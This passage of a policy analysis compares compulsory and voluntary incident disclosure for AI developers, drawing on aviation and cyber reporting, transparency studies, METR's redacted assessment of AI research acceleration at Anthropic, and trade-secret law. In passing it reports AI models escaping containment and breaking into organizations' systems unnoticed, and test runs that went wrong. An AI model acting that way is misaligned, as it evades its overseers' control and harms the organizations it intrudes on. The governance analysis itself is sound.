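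A company may also decide that breaking the disclosure law is cheaper than obeying it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally withhold details of their training data, because an honest answer could expose them to much larger penalties under copyright or privacy law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, whereas the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Higher fines would weaken the incentive to withhold information, but it would remain whenever disclosing an offence would cost the company more than the fine.

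The most serious objection to compelled disclosure is that it can discourage companies from producing information in the first place. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that requiring sellers to disclose any test results can lead them to stop testing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the results, so the seller tests and publishes to dispel that suspicion. A disclosure rule removes this incentive because buyers then believe that a silent seller has no results.

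SB 53's summaries of internal-use assessments have this weakness. The EU AI Act partly avoids it by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to test them and hand over the results. This requirement works only if regulators can recognize an inadequate test, which is much harder than noticing a missing document. No clear public evidence shows that a developer has cut back its testing to avoid a disclosure duty, though such a decision would leave little trace.

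### Aviation's two systems

US airlines and other aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The government learns of smaller mistakes and near misses mostly through the voluntary, confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use. NASA analysts read the reports, remove details that would identify anyone and publish many of them in a searchable database.

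The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same airport six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA also agreed not to use the reports to punish people. It generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The program has received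 around two million reports since 1976.

Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because they come only from people who choose to report. They are most useful for revealing events that leave no visible damage and that only the people involved know about. A developer's failure to contain an AI system is often this kind of event.

AI governance would have trouble copying two features of the aviation system. First, individuals send the reports, so the government does not depend on an airline's willingness to disclose embarrassing information. An AI version would have to let engineers write directly to a body that cannot fine their employer. The EU's AI Office has a confidential tool for insiders, but it also enforces the rules, and the FAA gave up a similar dual role within a year. Second, investigators can check an operator's compulsory report against radar data, flight recorders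 and the aircraft itself. After an AI incident, much of the equivalent evidence is in the developer's own logs.

### The slow move to compulsory cyber reports

US cybersecurity policy relied on voluntary cooperation for longer. A 2015 law protected companies from liability for sharing information about threats but did not require them to report attacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that major attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline fuel network led Congress to pass a mandatory reporting law in 2022.

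The FBI later got an unusually good measure of how much voluntary reporting had missed. For seven months it had secret access to the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive, so it could compare the gang's victims with the reports it had received. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. These victims had a much better reason to come forward than AI developers do, because the FBI could help them unlock their data.

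The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organizations to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would have covered an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Companies objected that the rule would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*.

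CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. It sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. More than four and a half years after Congress voted to require reporting, CISA still depended on private companies to volunteer reports. The 2015 law behind the voluntary system also lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes.

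The 2022 law compels companies to report but gives the reports protections like those in aviation. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot use them to punish the company. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators and prosecutors, so a company does better by reporting on time.

Congress could use the same design for AI incidents, but it would have to offer less than full immunity. The cyber law protects organizations that someone else has attacked, whereas an AI developer may have caused the harm it is reporting, so full immunity would be hard to justify to the victims. Reports from the victims themselves would not be enough, since two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

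### Studies of what AI developers disclose

Most of the evidence on AI companies covers what they publish, which is easier to count than what they tell governments in private. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 15 companies that made commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

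The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Some of the companies barely train models of their own. The low security score is therefore weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights, but it does show that the White House accepted promises without arranging for anyone to check them.

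*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The index revised its questions and added companies, which probably explains part of the fall.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking, and the index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but have little reason to stand out. If silence hurt companies as much as Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts, the most open of the five would have scored well above the others, which would then have had to disclose more. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which often question suppliers closely, so companies seem to disclose the most when their customers penalize silence.

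California's legislature similarly found in SB 53 that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent or detailed enough. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces these findings.

There is less evidence about compulsory disclosure because most of the laws are new. Many providers neglected the summaries of training content that the EU requires, but the Commission could not fine anyone in the first year, so the requirement was not much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

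*Deviant Machines* compares the published record of AI incidents with crime statistics, which leave out what criminologists call the "dark figure" of unreported offences. It also finds nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside SB 53's definition. The paper singles out UK AISI's study of Claude Mythos 5 as "a state-authored record with a denominator". Readers can calculate a rate because the institute published the total number of runs, 43, as well as the nine that went wrong. Voluntary blog posts and compulsory incident reports usually omit the total.

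### What METR learned by consent and could not publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an alternative to both publication and legal demands. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

METR, the nonprofit that had also examined the summer's break-ins, used such access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's summary, quoted in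 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data included test scores for unreleased models, the computation used at different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

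A standing reporting duty would probably not have produced this estimate. No legislator had thought to require such an estimate, and METR had to work it out from scattered records and interviews with staff. A company that expected a fine might have allowed those interviews only with lawyers present.

But Anthropic controlled what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the company could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. A government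 would want that analysis because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

The private material also showed how a volunteered public document can leave out doubt. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was probably defensible, since the company's central estimate was slightly below 2, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning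 threshold.

METR criticized Anthropic even though it depended on the company's consent. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. But the redactions seem to have become more of a problem. In October 2025, METR (2025) had considered Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, mentioned no important redactions beyond those it noted. The comparison is imperfect because the November assessment dealt with Anthropic's research methods, which are closer to its commercial secrets. Still, as AI does more of the research, evidence about risk will increasingly concern those methods.

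Readers of the November assessment must therefore trust METR's judgment for much of its case. About six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators to have settled methods. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

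### How confidentiality law affects candor

A developer that fears publication may be more open with an agency that can keep the information confidential. The leading case on trade secrets in government hands is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research on their health and environmental effects. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may not take such property without paying for it.

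Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could seek compensation if the agency disclosed that data. Later amendments gave companies notice that the agency might use and disclose what they submitted. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after those amendments, because it had accepted their terms in return for permission to sell its products.

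A legislature that wants to publish developers' safety evidence should therefore say so before collecting it. Even then, AI developers could argue, as Monsanto could not, that they receive nothing comparable in return, because they need no licence to sell a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The court treated the lists as trade secrets and did not accept that being allowed to sell cigarettes was a fair exchange for them.

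Freedom-of-information law once gave companies a reason to volunteer information. The federal act exempts confidential commercial information, but for decades courts disagreed about what "confidential" meant. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group wanted safety reports that the nuclear industry had voluntarily given its regulator on condition that they stay private. The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency could withhold volunteered information if the company would not normally make it public. To withhold compelled information, the agency had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or damage a government interest, such as its ability to get reliable information in the future.

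Under that rule, a developer that volunteered its red-teaming results would have had better protection than one that waited for a demand. The judges wanted agencies to keep receiving volunteered information. The ruling applied even if the regulator could have compelled the reports but chose not to, so it also gave agencies a reason to avoid using their legal powers.

The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each shop received through food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Nobody has to prove competitive harm, even if the law required the company to submit the information. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary, so a careful developer would still ask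 for one.

As a result, fear of public records requests no longer gives an American developer much reason to prefer voluntary disclosure. The developer may still fear that officials will use its answers against it, a concern the aviation and cyber laws address by limiting punishment.

A British committee is testing how far a promise of secrecy can go. On 27 November 2026, the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

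The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This was only a request. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they have no practical way to force a company whose records are in the United States to comply. A confidential copy would largely address the reason White gave, since competitors would learn nothing from it if it stayed confidential. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need a different reason, such as doubt that the committee could keep the report secure.
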